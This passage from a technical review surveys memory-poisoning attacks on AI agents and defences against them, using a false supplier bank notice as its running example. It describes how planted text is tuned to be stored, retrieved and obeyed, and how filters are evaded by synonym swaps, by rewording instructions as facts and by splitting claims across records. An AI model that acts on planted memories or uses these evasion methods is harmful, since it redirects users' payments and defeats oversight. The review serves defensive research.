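| List of facts that the assistant edits | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% |
| Conversation text in searchable chunks | 85% | 80% |
| Recent conversation kept in the context window | 100% | 60% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% |

Success rates were already high when the user raised the subject straight away, and they didn't decline steadily as sessions passed. But they depended heavily on the order of the ordinary sessions. In 20 repeats with those sessions shuffled, success rates for the searchable chunks had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so a single figure for this attack is a rough guide at best.

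Das and colleagues point out that splitting the instruction can stop the attack. A system that stores text in short pieces may retrieve the piece that mentions tax but miss the piece that contains the action to take.

The result supports part of the argument about gaps in the store. The ordinary sessions avoided the sensitive subjects, so when the user raised one, few other memories would have competed with the instruction for retrieval. But none of the four memory types had a novelty gate, and the instruction arrived at the start of each run, when nearly any input would have looked new.

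### Tuning one step can weaken another

An attacker who adds words to make a text easier to retrieve may make it harder to store. Zang and colleagues measured this in September 2026 with four existing attacks on four memory systems. The harmful content survived storage in 59.4% of cases before tuning for retrieval and 47.3% after, apparently because the extra words diluted the false claim.

Storing the text can undo some of the tuning. The systems retrieved the original text 93.1% of the time when the experimenters placed it directly in the store. The rate fell to 77.9% when the memory system rewrote the text first, because rewriting removed some of the words that matched future requests.

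This is the closest measured evidence of a conflict between storage and retrieval, but it doesn't show how a novelty gate would behave, because none of the four memory systems scores novelty the way SAGE or D-MEM does. With a novelty gate, matching words could also make the text look familiar and so less likely to be stored, but only if the store already held something on the subject.

Zang and colleagues then built an attack called PipePoison that tunes all the steps together. The attacker runs private copies of common agents, finds the step where the text fails, and revises the text to get past it. This took 4.6 rounds on average when the private copy matched the victim's system. The table compares PipePoison with adapted versions of six earlier attacks, with results averaged over 12 combinations of agent and memory system.

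| Attack | Stored with its purpose intact | Retrieved in any form | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie Agents | 23% | 61% | 19% |
| ER-MIA | 38% | 71% | 29% |
| Sleeper | 41% | 81% | 36% |
| GhostWriter | 42% | 76% | 32% |
| MINJA | 58% | 88% | 48% |
| MemMorph | 63% | 86% | 54% |
| PipePoison | 76% | 94% | 73% |

Retrieval can exceed storage in this table because the retrieval figure includes memories that came from the planted text but had lost the harmful part. MINJA's fall from 88% to 48% is mostly explained by the fact that only 58% of attempts left a harmful memory to act on. The paper instead cites the fall as evidence that agents often ignore what they retrieve. If the agent acted only where the harmful content had survived, it did so in 76% to 96% of those cases, depending on the attack. Storage was the main obstacle for every attack in the table.

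Agents stored GhostWriter's text far more often in its own tests, where they turned every incoming message into a memory, than in tests by Zang and colleagues, where the planted text was returned with two other items. Planted text is stored less often when other items are returned with it. PipePoison's text was stored in 75% to 83% of cases when it was the only item returned, compared with 52% to 61% when ten items were returned.

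The same study varied the number of memories stored and the number retrieved per request. The stores normally held 1,000 ordinary memories, including the correct answers to the test questions. With 3,000 memories, PipePoison still succeeded in 59% to 69% of cases. In the re-test of MINJA, by contrast, six records nearly stopped the attack. One likely reason for the difference is that PipePoison's text had already been tuned against 1,000 ordinary memories. Retrieving one memory per request instead of five cut PipePoison's success from between 67% and 73% to between 34% and 39%.

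Related memories compete more strongly with a planted memory than unrelated ones do. In a test that ranked older memories lower, PipePoison succeeded 57% to 66% of the time after 100 later sessions on unrelated subjects, and 49% to 59% of the time when those sessions covered related subjects. This fits the argument about gaps, although the difference is modest.

### Retrieved but not followed

MemoryDojo, the benchmark Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, gave different results for where attacks fail. Its tasks cover office work, travel, banking and messaging. The table shows how often agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved and followed a planted instruction, such as one to send the attacker money, in later tasks of the same kind. It covers both the original and the tuned wording.

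| Memory system | Retrieved, original | Followed when retrieved, original | Retrieved, tuned | Followed when retrieved, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 23% | 93% | 47% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 23% | 31% | 30% |
| Letta | 65% | 24% | 72% | 64% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 14% | 72% | 29% |
| Memora | 86% | 24% | 93% | 32% |

Four of the five systems stored the original instruction in at least 98% of runs, and Mem0 stored it in 61%. The biggest loss for most systems came after retrieval, when agents usually did not follow the instruction. For A-MEM and Letta, tuning mainly made the agent more likely to follow it.

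Graphiti is an exception because retrieval hindered the attack. It stores each session in full but searches a separate set of facts about people and things. In a banking run the researchers inspected, the stored session contained the planted instruction word for word, but the facts Graphiti returned did not include it.

The two studies disagree about the main obstacle, probably because they planted different kinds of content. Zang and colleagues mostly planted false facts and preferences relevant to the later question, such as which share to recommend to an investor. An instruction to send money is irrelevant to most banking tasks, so an agent has more reason to ignore it. If that explanation is right, the false notice about a supplier's account is more like the content Zang and colleagues planted, since an employee who asks the assistant to pay the supplier needs that information.

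### What makes an agent believe a memory

Relevance to the task seems to matter most. When Yang and colleagues mixed several kinds of work in one sequence, agents retrieved planted instructions less often during unrelated tasks. The rate at which they followed the instructions they retrieved fell even more.

How often an agent retrieves and follows a planted instruction also depends on the model. With the same tuned text and the Letta memory system, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the instruction in every later task but carried it out in only 15% of them. GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved it in 72% and carried it out in 46%. A high retrieval rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger to a particular agent.

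Piehl and colleagues compared different wordings of the planted memory. With a small Llama model and A-MEM, memories that contradicted a fact lowered the F1 score by 10%, while memories that told the model to deny knowing anything about the subject lowered it by 27%. With the larger GPT-oss model, the drops were 2% and 5%. On Mem0, both models' scores fell by at least half with either wording. Mem0 may have deleted the correct facts because the planted memories contradicted them, but the experiment didn't test this.

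Agents may also respond differently to a stated fact and to a record of past work. ExpeL, which stores such records, was the hardest agent for GhostWriter to influence, yet MINJA and *MemoryGraft* rely on agents copying such records. These findings could be consistent if a model copies the method from an example but takes details such as names and addresses from the current request. In that case, a false account number would be more dangerous as a stored fact, while an instruction to skip a security check would be more dangerous as part of an example.

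A planted memory can gain authority from where it appears. Das and colleagues note that many agents place retrieved memories in the system prompt, which models learn to weight more heavily than outside documents. A claim from a stranger's email can therefore reappear in a later session as part of the agent's instructions. Yang and colleagues suggest that repetition can also add authority, because several copies in memory can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

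An attacker who wants the memory to go unnoticed has less freedom in wording it. *MemIncept* describes this as a dilemma, because openly harmful records are effective but easy to detect, while harmless-looking ones often change little. Its solution is a group of queries that each resemble what a victim would ask, but whose records lead the agent to the attacker's result only in combination. Such a group might be harder to get past a novelty gate than a single record, because each new record on the same subject would look less novel than the one before.

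Evidence from the current task, such as a tool result or the account number on an invoice, can override a conflicting memory, but none of these experiments measured how often this happens. The PipePoison tests come closest. In those tests, agents followed the false memory in 73% of cases even though the store also held the correct answers. But those correct answers were memories too, and an agent might give more weight to an invoice it has just opened.

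## Checking content before it is stored

Checking content when it is stored can stop an attack before the agent retrieves anything false. But nearly all the content checked is harmless, so a poorly designed check could discard useful memories every day to stop a rare attack.

### Filters that look for instructions

The most obvious check is a prompt-injection detector, which looks for text that tries to give the model orders. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026), the developer of the open-source memory system Aegis, compared several detectors as filters on an agent's memory. The tests included direct attacks, indirect attacks like those hidden in tool results, and 339 harmless sentences containing words that often appear in attacks.

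| Detector | Direct attacks caught | Indirect attacks caught | Harmless sentences blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern matching | 14% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 23% | 0% | 6.5% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41% | 66% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 83% | 67% | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 76% | 93% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, rules only | 14% | 62% | 1.5% |
| Aegis, rules and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 83% | 3.5% |

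Aegis's 83% and the 1.5% figure come from different versions of the filter, although the paper's summary pairs them. The 62% reflects indirect attacks caught by a separate filter for leaked passwords, because the attack texts contained strings that looked like credentials. Aegis's rules against injection caught none of these attacks.

The DeBERTa detector would be a poor choice for an office that often discusses computer security, because it blocked more than 40% of the harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. It blocked about 4% of ordinary text, while the other detectors in the table blocked 0.4% or less.

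Detection can also depend on the attacker's tone. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested two more detectors on the GhostWriter messages. DataFilter, a model trained to find injections, caught none. PromptArmor, which asks a general-purpose model to look for injections, caught 85% of the messages worded as orders but only 6% of those that politely stated a false fact or made a request.

### Plausible false facts

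False facts that contain no instructions are the hardest for these filters to catch. Karunanidhi tested such facts using 120 questions about a user's past conversations. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges stating a wrong answer, such as that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store.

Aegis's filters blocked none of the false memories. The agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, and a false memory ranked first in retrieval for every question. The attacker knew the questions and reused their key words, but didn't refine the text by trial and error.

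A filter cannot detect a plain false fact from its wording. The false notice on the supplier's page might differ from a genuine one only in the account number, and a filter would need the right number to tell them apart. Karunanidhi therefore considers this a limit of all filters that examine only the text. The argument is convincing, but it does not rule out checks that compare a claim with other information, such as existing memories or a second source.

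### Stricter rules about what to save

A developer can also narrow the write policy. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* calls a precise policy on what the agent may and may not store the simplest first line of defence. For example, a rule against saving bank details from web pages would keep the false notice out of the office assistant's memory, but it would also block any genuine change of account that the supplier announced on its site.

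*When Agents Remember Too Much* tested three increasingly strict policies as part of a defence called AM-Sentry. Under the loosest, a language model simply decides whether a memory is likely to be useful. Under the middle policy, the model gives four scores between 0 and 1, and a program combines them:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

Here u is the memory's usefulness and r is its reliability. The type score t is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score o is 1 for something the user said and 0.2 for an email from an untrusted sender. AM-Sentry stores the memory if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

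An instruction in an untrusted email has a V of 0.8 (1 × 0.8), so AM-Sentry rejects it. A fact always has a V of 0, wherever it came from. If the model rates the false account number as essential but completely unreliable, U is 0.6, which is high enough for the number to be stored. The middle policy therefore can't keep out a false statement that the model classes as a fact and rates as essential.

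The strictest policy uses seven scores, including ones for the memory's source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. It rejects outright any memory that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully. A second model then checks for signs that the text manipulated the first one. This policy would probably reject the false bank notice because acting on it would redirect payments, but it might reject a genuine notice for the same reason.

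The loosest policy admitted about 97% of the politely worded GhostWriter messages in tests on GPT-5.4-mini and 80% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The middle policy admitted between 70% and 84% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 71% at best on GPT-5.4-mini. The strictest admitted an average of 15% across those three models but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, apparently because the small model couldn't handle the detailed checklist. A-MAC, by comparison, admitted 84%.

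The checks made the stronger models only slightly less useful. The researchers tested the agents' recall and tool use on a simulated working week. With A-MEM as the memory system, most models' scores for word overlap with the correct answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the strictest policy or when a second screen checked memories at retrieval. Llama lost accuracy even under the loosest policy because it blocked many harmless memories.

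These results apply to attackers who didn't know about the defence. The researchers chose the weights by intuition. An attacker who knew the middle policy's formula could bring V down to 0 by rewording an instruction as a fact.

### Checking again at retrieval

AM-Sentry's second part screens memories after the agent retrieves them. A language model removes any memory that is irrelevant to the request, contains instructions, contradicts trusted information or makes an unverifiable claim from an untrusted source. Together with the strictest storage policy, this screen reduced the overall attack success rate to below 12% on three of the models and 20% on Llama. It also brought the two looser policies to similar levels of protection.

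A screen at retrieval checks a memory every time the agent fetches it, so it can remove the same useful memory more than once. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured removals in harmless conversations, using a simpler screen that checked each memory without the user's question or the message the memory came from. The screen removed 2.2% of the memories it checked, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory.

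An annotator and Bhowmik reviewed 50 of the dropped memories and found a good reason for dropping only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, although losing them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. Overall accuracy didn't fall measurably, though the test could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed how often the screen withheld evidence.

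Bhowmik also tested a model that checked each message for signs of attack before the system extracted memories from it. The model blocked three of 750 messages, the same three in each of three runs. Compared with an agent without defences, this check increased token use by 1.5% and the retrieval screen increased it by 3%. Bhowmik suggests giving the retrieval screen the user's question and the original message. AM-Sentry's screen already receives the question, which may help explain why it did little harm.

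### Comparing a claim with other text

A consistency check tests whether other text supports a candidate memory. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes one designed to catch details that a language model makes up while extracting memories. The gate prompts a model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source text supports the candidate, and stores the candidate if the average rating is at least 0.7.

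Like A-MAC's confidence score, this check can't catch a false statement in the source text. It can catch an attacker's claim only by using text the attacker didn't write.

Two of Zhang and Li's tests come closer to this, because the gate compared each new claim with facts already in memory. For these tests, they took facts from real conversations and made a false copy of each by changing one detail. A third test used short synthetic texts, and the gate compared each claim with its source. The table gives results for the model Qwen2.5-32B. The percentages of false facts admitted were calculated from the other published rates.

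| Test | Correct facts admitted | False facts admitted | False share of admitted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts | 100% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 58% | 30% | 34.1% |
| Shorter conversations (MSC) | 93% | 54% | 36.7% |

Without the gate, half of the facts admitted in each test would have been false. In the conversations, the gate still admitted many false facts, and in the longer ones it rejected 42% of the correct facts. These results are disappointing because the researchers had placed the correct version of every fact in memory. Zhang and Li explain that people in the long conversations often implied facts or spread them over many messages, while the gate looked for explicit support. With a stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the gate admitted 68% of the correct facts, and the proportion of admitted facts that were false fell to 19%.

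Comparing claims with memory would also make new information harder to store. The gate's prompt reserves a rating of about 0.5 for ambiguous cases, which is too low for storage. If the model gave that rating to claims that memory neither supports nor contradicts, the gate would reject the invented loyalty scheme and also the first true statement about any new supplier, both of which a novelty gate would favour.

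An attacker can also divide a claim among several memories. In an example from Gao and colleagues' *MemPoison* benchmark, one message says that a company has two systems for releasing software, another says that the newer one is faster, and a third gives an attacker's address as the newer system's location. Each statement is plausible alone, and the harm appears only when the agent retrieves them together. In tests on the benchmark's 1,227 cases, consistency checks before storage greatly reduced attacks that used a single harmful record, but didn't reliably stop divided claims or instructions that take effect only in a particular situation, such as the monthly financial report.

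### Separating evidence from belief

A system can record that it saw a claim without treating the claim as true. *Before It Persists* describes SAGE-Mem, which is different from the novelty gate SAGE. SAGE-Mem stores observations as evidence and promotes them to beliefs only if they have enough support, come from independent sources and don't conflict with one another. If the office assistant used it, the false bank notice could remain in memory as a claim from a web page, while the assistant continued to pay the old account.

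On an adversarial version of the LoCoMo benchmark, the researchers observed no planted content getting past SAGE-Mem at a cautious setting. However, the agent completed only 46.0% of ordinary tasks under attack, compared with 64.2% with a defence that acted only at retrieval. Waiting for support before storing content apparently withheld information that the agent needed. A looser setting might have let the agent complete more tasks, but with weaker protection.

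The same study adapted the idea to web browsing in a policy called BrowseGuard, which blocked all 388 attempts to overwrite a correct answer in memory, including paraphrased ones. The agent's task score was 0.155, close to the 0.160 it scored without attacks. This is good evidence that BrowseGuard works against this one type of attack, but the score without attacks was already so low that it had little room to fall.

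BrowseGuard was less effective against a broader set of attacks, some of which hid text in images or captions. An extended version reduced the share of attacks that reached memory from 25.5% to 3.7%, but contamination at retrieval fell only from 56.4% to 36.9%. The agent still often saw bad content, even though few attacks reached memory.

### Checks in commercial products

Microsoft describes two checks on what Microsoft 365 Copilot saves. Prompt-injection classifiers inspect content and remove malicious parts before anything enters memory. When Copilot explicitly calls its memory tool, a check called Task Adherence tests whether that action matches what the user wanted. Copilot also records memory updates in an organisation's audit log so that security staff can investigate them.

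Task Adherence is well suited to catching the delayed attack Microsoft describes, in which an unrelated message from the user leads the assistant to save an attacker's content. It might have more trouble catching a false fact. If an employee asked Copilot to remember the supplier's details from a web page, saving the false account number would match the request, and the text would contain no instruction for the classifiers to find. Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks these checks stop or how much harmless content they remove.

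The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* recommends checking everything that can enter memory, including tool results, messages from other agents and summaries of older memories. The checks cover an input's format, then its content, then whether it fits the current task. The guide advises developers to block clearly harmful inputs and queue ambiguous ones for a person to review, with a record of the agent, session, time and source. It presents this as good practice and reports no tests of it.

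### Holding surprising content until another source confirms it

A system that treats novelty as a warning sign could hold a surprising claim outside the main memory until a second, independent source confirms it. Calculating the novelty score would take little compute, as Wang and colleagues found with SAGE.

The main difficulty is that most surprising inputs are harmless. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 surprising inputs are malicious, and that a check catches 90% of those but also wrongly holds 10% of the rest:

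0.9 × 10 = 9 malicious inputs caught

0.1 × 990 = 99 sound memories delayed

The system holds back 108 inputs, and only one in twelve of them is malicious. But only one of the 892 inputs that enter the memory immediately is malicious, or about 0.1% instead of 1%. The next table shows how the result changes when the invented numbers change, assuming that the check always catches 90% of malicious inputs.

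| Malicious inputs per 1,000 | Sound inputs wrongly held | Malicious inputs caught | Sound memories delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 99.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 | 99 |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 90 |

When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few attacks. If a person needed two minutes to review each held input, the 108 in the original example would take 3.6 hours. Automatically checking inputs against other sources would save that time, but many true facts appear in only one place. A supplier might announce its holiday closure only on its own website, so the memory could remain in quarantine until it was no longer useful.

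The second source must also be something the attacker couldn't have written. For a change of bank account, an employee could phone the supplier on a number the office already had. A phone call is a reasonable way to prevent a rare and costly mistake, but not to check every new fact.

Novelty scores tend to miss contradictions, but a rule that looks for conflicting numbers could catch some of them. In *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that hides a new memory if its numbers conflict with those in a trusted one. In a store with 500 background memories, attacks succeeded 52% of the time without a defence. Hiding memories that came from untrusted sources reduced this to 37% with no loss of accuracy. The rule about numbers lowered the success rate further, but accuracy without an attack fell by 8 percentage points.

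Nobody appears to have tested a quarantine that novelty triggers, so the 90% and 10% in the example are only assumptions.

### Detectors that measure embeddings

The closest evidence comes from *MEMSAD*, the detector that compares each candidate memory with past user questions. It rejects any that score more than two standard deviations above the average similarity for harmless memories. This targets content designed to be easily retrieved rather than content that looks new.

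In a test with 1,000 harmless synthetic memories, MEMSAD caught 40% of the memories planted by MINJA, the query-only attack, and 20% of those planted by InjecMEM. It caught none from AgentPoison at first, but caught all of them once its question history included the attack's trigger phrase. MEMSAD blocked no harmless memories. Several defences combined caught every planted memory, but they relied heavily on a hidden mark that the system adds to legitimate entries. The mark helps only if the developer controls everything that enters memory, and it can fail when an agent saves content automatically.

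MEMSAD has a mathematical guarantee because detection and retrieval both use similarity to the user's questions. If an attacker gradually moves a memory's embedding away from those questions, the memory becomes harder to detect but also harder to retrieve. The guarantee strictly applies only to a simpler version of the score than the one tested, and it assumes that the attacker can change the embedding only in small, continuous steps.

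The researchers replaced an average of four or five words in each planted memory with synonyms. This lowered similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02, but that was enough for 80% of the MINJA memories and all of those from the other two attacks to escape detection. The system still retrieved them as often as before. Adding a comparison of letter sequences caught only 40% of the reworded InjecMEM memories.

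Replacing words with synonyms would probably be less useful against a quarantine based on novelty, because it would change the embedding only slightly and barely affect a high novelty score. The attacker would instead have to make the claim resemble stored memories, for example by putting the false account number in the office's usual invoice wording.

### How much to admit

A memory system can also reduce risk by storing less, though how much usefulness it loses depends on what it leaves out. Zang, Cao and colleagues split conversations into small pieces, had a language model rank them by likely usefulness, and stored only the highest-ranked share. They tested 11 models on questions from two benchmarks, with attacks based on MINJA and on the documents Pulipaka and colleagues used to plant memories.

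With fewer than 30% of the pieces stored, attacks almost never succeeded, but the agents answered at most about 15% to 20% of questions correctly. As the share rose to 50%, correct answers increased to between 20% and 42%, while attacks generally still succeeded less than 10% of the time. Beyond that, the attack success rate rose sharply, reaching 37% to 64% when everything was stored.

How the pieces were ranked for storage mattered, as well as how many were stored. In a test with one model and half of the pieces stored, 43% to 47% of answers were correct and 2% to 8% of attacks succeeded when the pieces were ranked by usefulness. When they were stored in the order they arrived, 33% of answers were correct and 27% of attacks succeeded.

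Treating 50% as a safe limit would be risky. The low success rates may partly reflect attacks that needed several pieces to work. One sentence with a false account number could enter memory whole at a much lower setting if the model ranked it as useful. The experiment also ranked harmful and helpful conversations separately, so the two never competed for a place in memory.

Four existing memory systems showed a similar pattern. The table gives the share of source material each one kept, and its results with and without its own process for merging and updating memories.

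| System | Material kept | Correct answers without attack, process off | Attack success, process off | Attack success, process on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 37% | 53% | 33% | 18% |
| A-MEM | 56% | 48% | 40% | 30% |
| Hindsight | 69% | 56% | 48% | 29% |
| LangMem | 75% | 53% | 47% | 23% |

Mem0 kept about half as much as LangMem but answered as many questions correctly. These systems differ in many other ways, so the amount kept may not fully explain the difference in risk. Turning on each system's own process lowered attack success much more than it changed accuracy.

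Restricting retrieval reduced accuracy more. When Zang and colleagues raised the number of memories retrieved per question from one to seven, all four systems answered roughly twice as many questions correctly without an attack. The attack success rate also rose, from 5–12% to 36–54%, because a longer list is more likely to include a planted memory that matches the question, just as it is more likely to include a true one.

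## Tracking where memories came from and limiting their authority

A false bank notice can read exactly like a true one, but it usually reaches an agent by a different route. Some defences therefore judge a memory by its provenance, a record of where it came from and which earlier material it draws on. They restrict what the memory can influence based on that record, however plausible the memory looks.

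### Why the label has to be separate from the text

A model that summarises a web page for memory often leaves out the source. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had six small language models turn outside content into memories, using a prompt that asked for helpful notes but not for a record of the source. In tests based on banking, travel and office tasks, 95.8% to 100% of the notes made the outside content look like the user's own history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed.

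Losing the source didn't always cause immediate harm. With one model, agents carried out the attacker's action in only 8.3% of cases, although 99% of the notes didn't show where the content came from. A test that counted only harmful actions would have missed most cases of lost sources.

Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies that rely on a language model. They first prompted the model to mention the source in the note itself, but attacks still succeeded in 97% to 100% of synthetic cases with two of the models. They then asked a model to work out a memory's origin just before an action. A lenient version let through 98% of attacks, and a strict version blocked every legitimate action. Ordinary software therefore has to set the source label and keep it in a field that the model can't edit.

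### Following the false account number

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a system of this kind called TMA-NM, which separates storing a claim from acting on it. The agent can store and recall whatever it reads, but payments, changes to settings and transfers of data must pass a gate that checks where the crucial details came from.

In March, the office assistant opens the supplier's page. A monitoring program outside the language model labels the text untrusted because it arrived through web browsing, so the text has no authority over the assistant's actions. The label depends only on the channel, so adding "confirmed by the bank" to the notice doesn't change it.

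The assistant then saves a one-sentence note about the new account. The assistant wrote the note, but the note inherits the page's label because it draws on the page. Sending the page through a trusted tool, such as a translation program, doesn't remove the label either, because TMA-NM treats a tool's output as untrusted if any of its inputs were.

Later, the memory system merges the note with an employee's correct record of the supplier's delivery day. In TMA-NM, the merged memory takes the label of its least trusted source. Xu and colleagues' own system, PPMF, applies the same rule to each claim separately, so the account number stays untrusted while the delivery day keeps its original label.

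In April, an employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and the assistant proposes a payment to the false account. The gate makes up to three checks:

1. Did an untrusted memory supply the account number? If not, the payment goes ahead.
2. If so, do at least two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, give the same number? If they do, the payment goes ahead.
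3. If they don't, has an employee approved this payment? If not, the gate blocks it.

The false account fails all three. Posting it on twenty more web pages wouldn't help the attacker, because none of those pages is a trusted source. An employee's approval is valid for only one payment, of a stated amount to a stated account, so the attacker can't swap in another account afterwards.

If the supplier really has changed banks, the payment is delayed until the trusted sources agree or an employee approves it. The assistant can still use the page to answer questions about delivery times.

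### Tests of TMA-NM

Louck recreated four published attacks and ran them on eight models. Two were *MemoryGraft* and Trojan Hippo. The third, MemMorph, plants false technical facts to change which tools an agent chooses, and the fourth plants a hidden instruction through ordinary conversation. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action under different defences. The content judge is a language model that looks for malicious memories, and the lineage rule blocks an action if a surviving record links the memory to an untrusted source.

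| Attack | No defence | Lineage rule | Content judge | TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Hippo | 78% | 78% | 44% | 0% |
| *MemoryGraft* | 41% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| MemMorph | 27% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Conversational attack | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 38.2% | 19.6% | 12.0% | 0% |

TMA-NM allowed none of the 1,152 attempts. The agents completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks with TMA-NM, the same number as with no defence.

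Louck's test program gave every planted memory the correct label, and the gate blocks any action that depends on an untrusted memory without corroboration or approval, which makes the zero result less surprising. The tests show that the rule works as designed and doesn't interfere with legitimate work, but they don't show that a real office would label everything correctly.

A test with Mem0 was more realistic because Mem0 rewrote the memories before storing them. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 attempts without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. The agents completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions in both conditions. The labels survived the rewriting because TMA-NM kept its own record of them outside Mem0.

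The main drawback is that a user had to approve every legitimate action that relied on an untrusted source without corroboration. When Louck removed the rule that lets trusted sources vouch for a claim, task completion in another set of tests fell from 96% to 77%. It is unknown how often two independent sources would be available in ordinary office work.

### What the formal guarantee assumes

Louck proved the guarantee for a simplified model with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement for two trusted sources. A program checked all 3,270 states the model could reach and found none in which an untrusted memory directed an action without corroboration or approval. Louck extended the argument to larger memories partly by computer and partly by hand, so the extension is not yet fully machine-checked.

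The guarantee requires correct labels, which means the monitoring program must be able to verify the channel that each input used. If an intruder takes over the company's supplier register, the false account arrives with a trusted label. Requiring two sources limits the damage, as long as the sources are independent. Louck tested this by making trusted sources vouch for false values:

| Compromised sources | Sources required | Attacks that succeeded |
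|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two, independent | 2 | 67% |
| Two that share an upstream system, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two that share an upstream system, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| Two, independent | 3 | 0% |

A supplier register and an accounts program may look like two sources even though one copies its data from the other. An administrator would need to know about the copying to count them as one source.

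The gate must also identify which memory supplied the account number. The number is easy to read because it is in a fixed field of the payment request, but tracing it back through the model's reasoning is harder. One of Louck's studies did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value or splitting it into pieces for the model to reassemble. *AGATE* (2026) describes a related system with approvals that an agent uses up. In its tests, checks that trace provenance by comparing content also had trouble with rewritten values and with legitimate reuse of the same content.

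### MemLineage and fading labels

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, take a different approach to labels. Each memory has a cryptographic signature, which shows who wrote it and reveals any later change. A signature alone wouldn't stop the false account, because the assistant really did write that note. MemLineage therefore also records which earlier items were in the context window when the assistant wrote each memory, and estimates how much each one influenced it:

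L(c) = max { L(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

L is an item's label, from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content, and c is the new memory. Each p is an earlier item that may have influenced c, w(p, c) is the estimated strength of that influence from 0 to 1, and τ is a threshold. The new memory gets the least trusted label among the items whose influence exceeds the threshold. If τ is 0.3 and the supplier's page has a label of 3 and an influence of 0.9 on the assistant's note, the note gets a label of 3.

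The label can disappear if the assistant keeps rewriting the note. Suppose a language model estimates the influence, starting at 0.9 and falling by 30% with each rewrite. The first five scores are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. The note keeps its label for four steps and loses it at the fifth, because no earlier item scores above the threshold. MemLineage then treats the memory as trusted by default.

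Counting everything in the context window as a full influence prevents this fading, but it also labels harmless notes that the assistant wrote while the page was open. Neither method helps if the software never recorded the page as an influence. Ouyang and Hou offer a strict setting that blocks sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded origin, but it would also block an email the user had directly asked the agent to remember to send.

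MemLineage's gate can be more helpful than one that only blocks, because it can also correct an action. For example, a payment rule might accept the recipient from a trusted bill or a fresh user request, but not from a web page. If the assistant proposes the false account and a trusted bill contains the true one, the gate can correct the account number and let the payment continue.

Ouyang and Hou tested this on six banking cases with an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The attack succeeded in all six cases without a defence and in none with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six original tasks when the gate only blocked payments, and four when the gate could correct them. But the test supplied the trusted bill details, which a real office would have to get from a reliable system.

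In 13 further constructed cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, blocking every sensitive action whenever untrusted text was present prevented all the tasks from being completed. Checking each detail separately allowed nine to be completed and still blocked all the attacker's values. The difference matters for an office assistant because its context window will usually contain some outside text.

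Louck argues that lineage records can't protect against every way of hiding a source. In tests of a rule modelled on MemLineage, 47% of attacks that disguised their origin succeeded. Making the rule reject memories of unclear origin stopped attacks that worked through the agent's own summaries, but attacks that passed false content through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time. Louck did not test the MemLineage software itself, so these figures apply to the general approach.

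### Ranking memories by origin

A memory system could also use origin to decide what the agent retrieves. After finding that Aegis's content filters blocked none of 360 plain false memories, Karunanidhi tested whether ranking trusted memories higher would limit the damage. Aegis ranks memories mainly by adding a score for trust to a score for similarity, so an untrusted memory can still come first if it matches the question closely enough. With the default settings, the similarity advantage it needs is

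0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175

Here 0.15 is the weight on trust, 0.7 is the difference in trust score between an ordinary conversation and untrusted content, and 0.60 is the weight on similarity. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32, more than enough to overcome the penalty. Accuracy was 31.7% with the default ranking and 30.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight on similarity to 0.45, which increased the required advantage to 0.544. The table shows the share of 120 questions the agent answered correctly with each of three versions of the memory store.

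| Contents of the store | Trust ranking off | Stronger trust ranking |
|---|---|---|
| False memories untrusted, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False memories and about a fifth of the harmless material untrusted | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the evidence needed for answers untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% is inflated because the untrusted harmless material was irrelevant to the questions, so ranking it lower also removed distractions. In the last row, the agent didn't retrieve the evidence for any question. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so under the stronger setting an untrusted memory can never outrank a trusted one with a similarity above 0.456. If there are enough trusted memories above that threshold, they will fill every place in the results.

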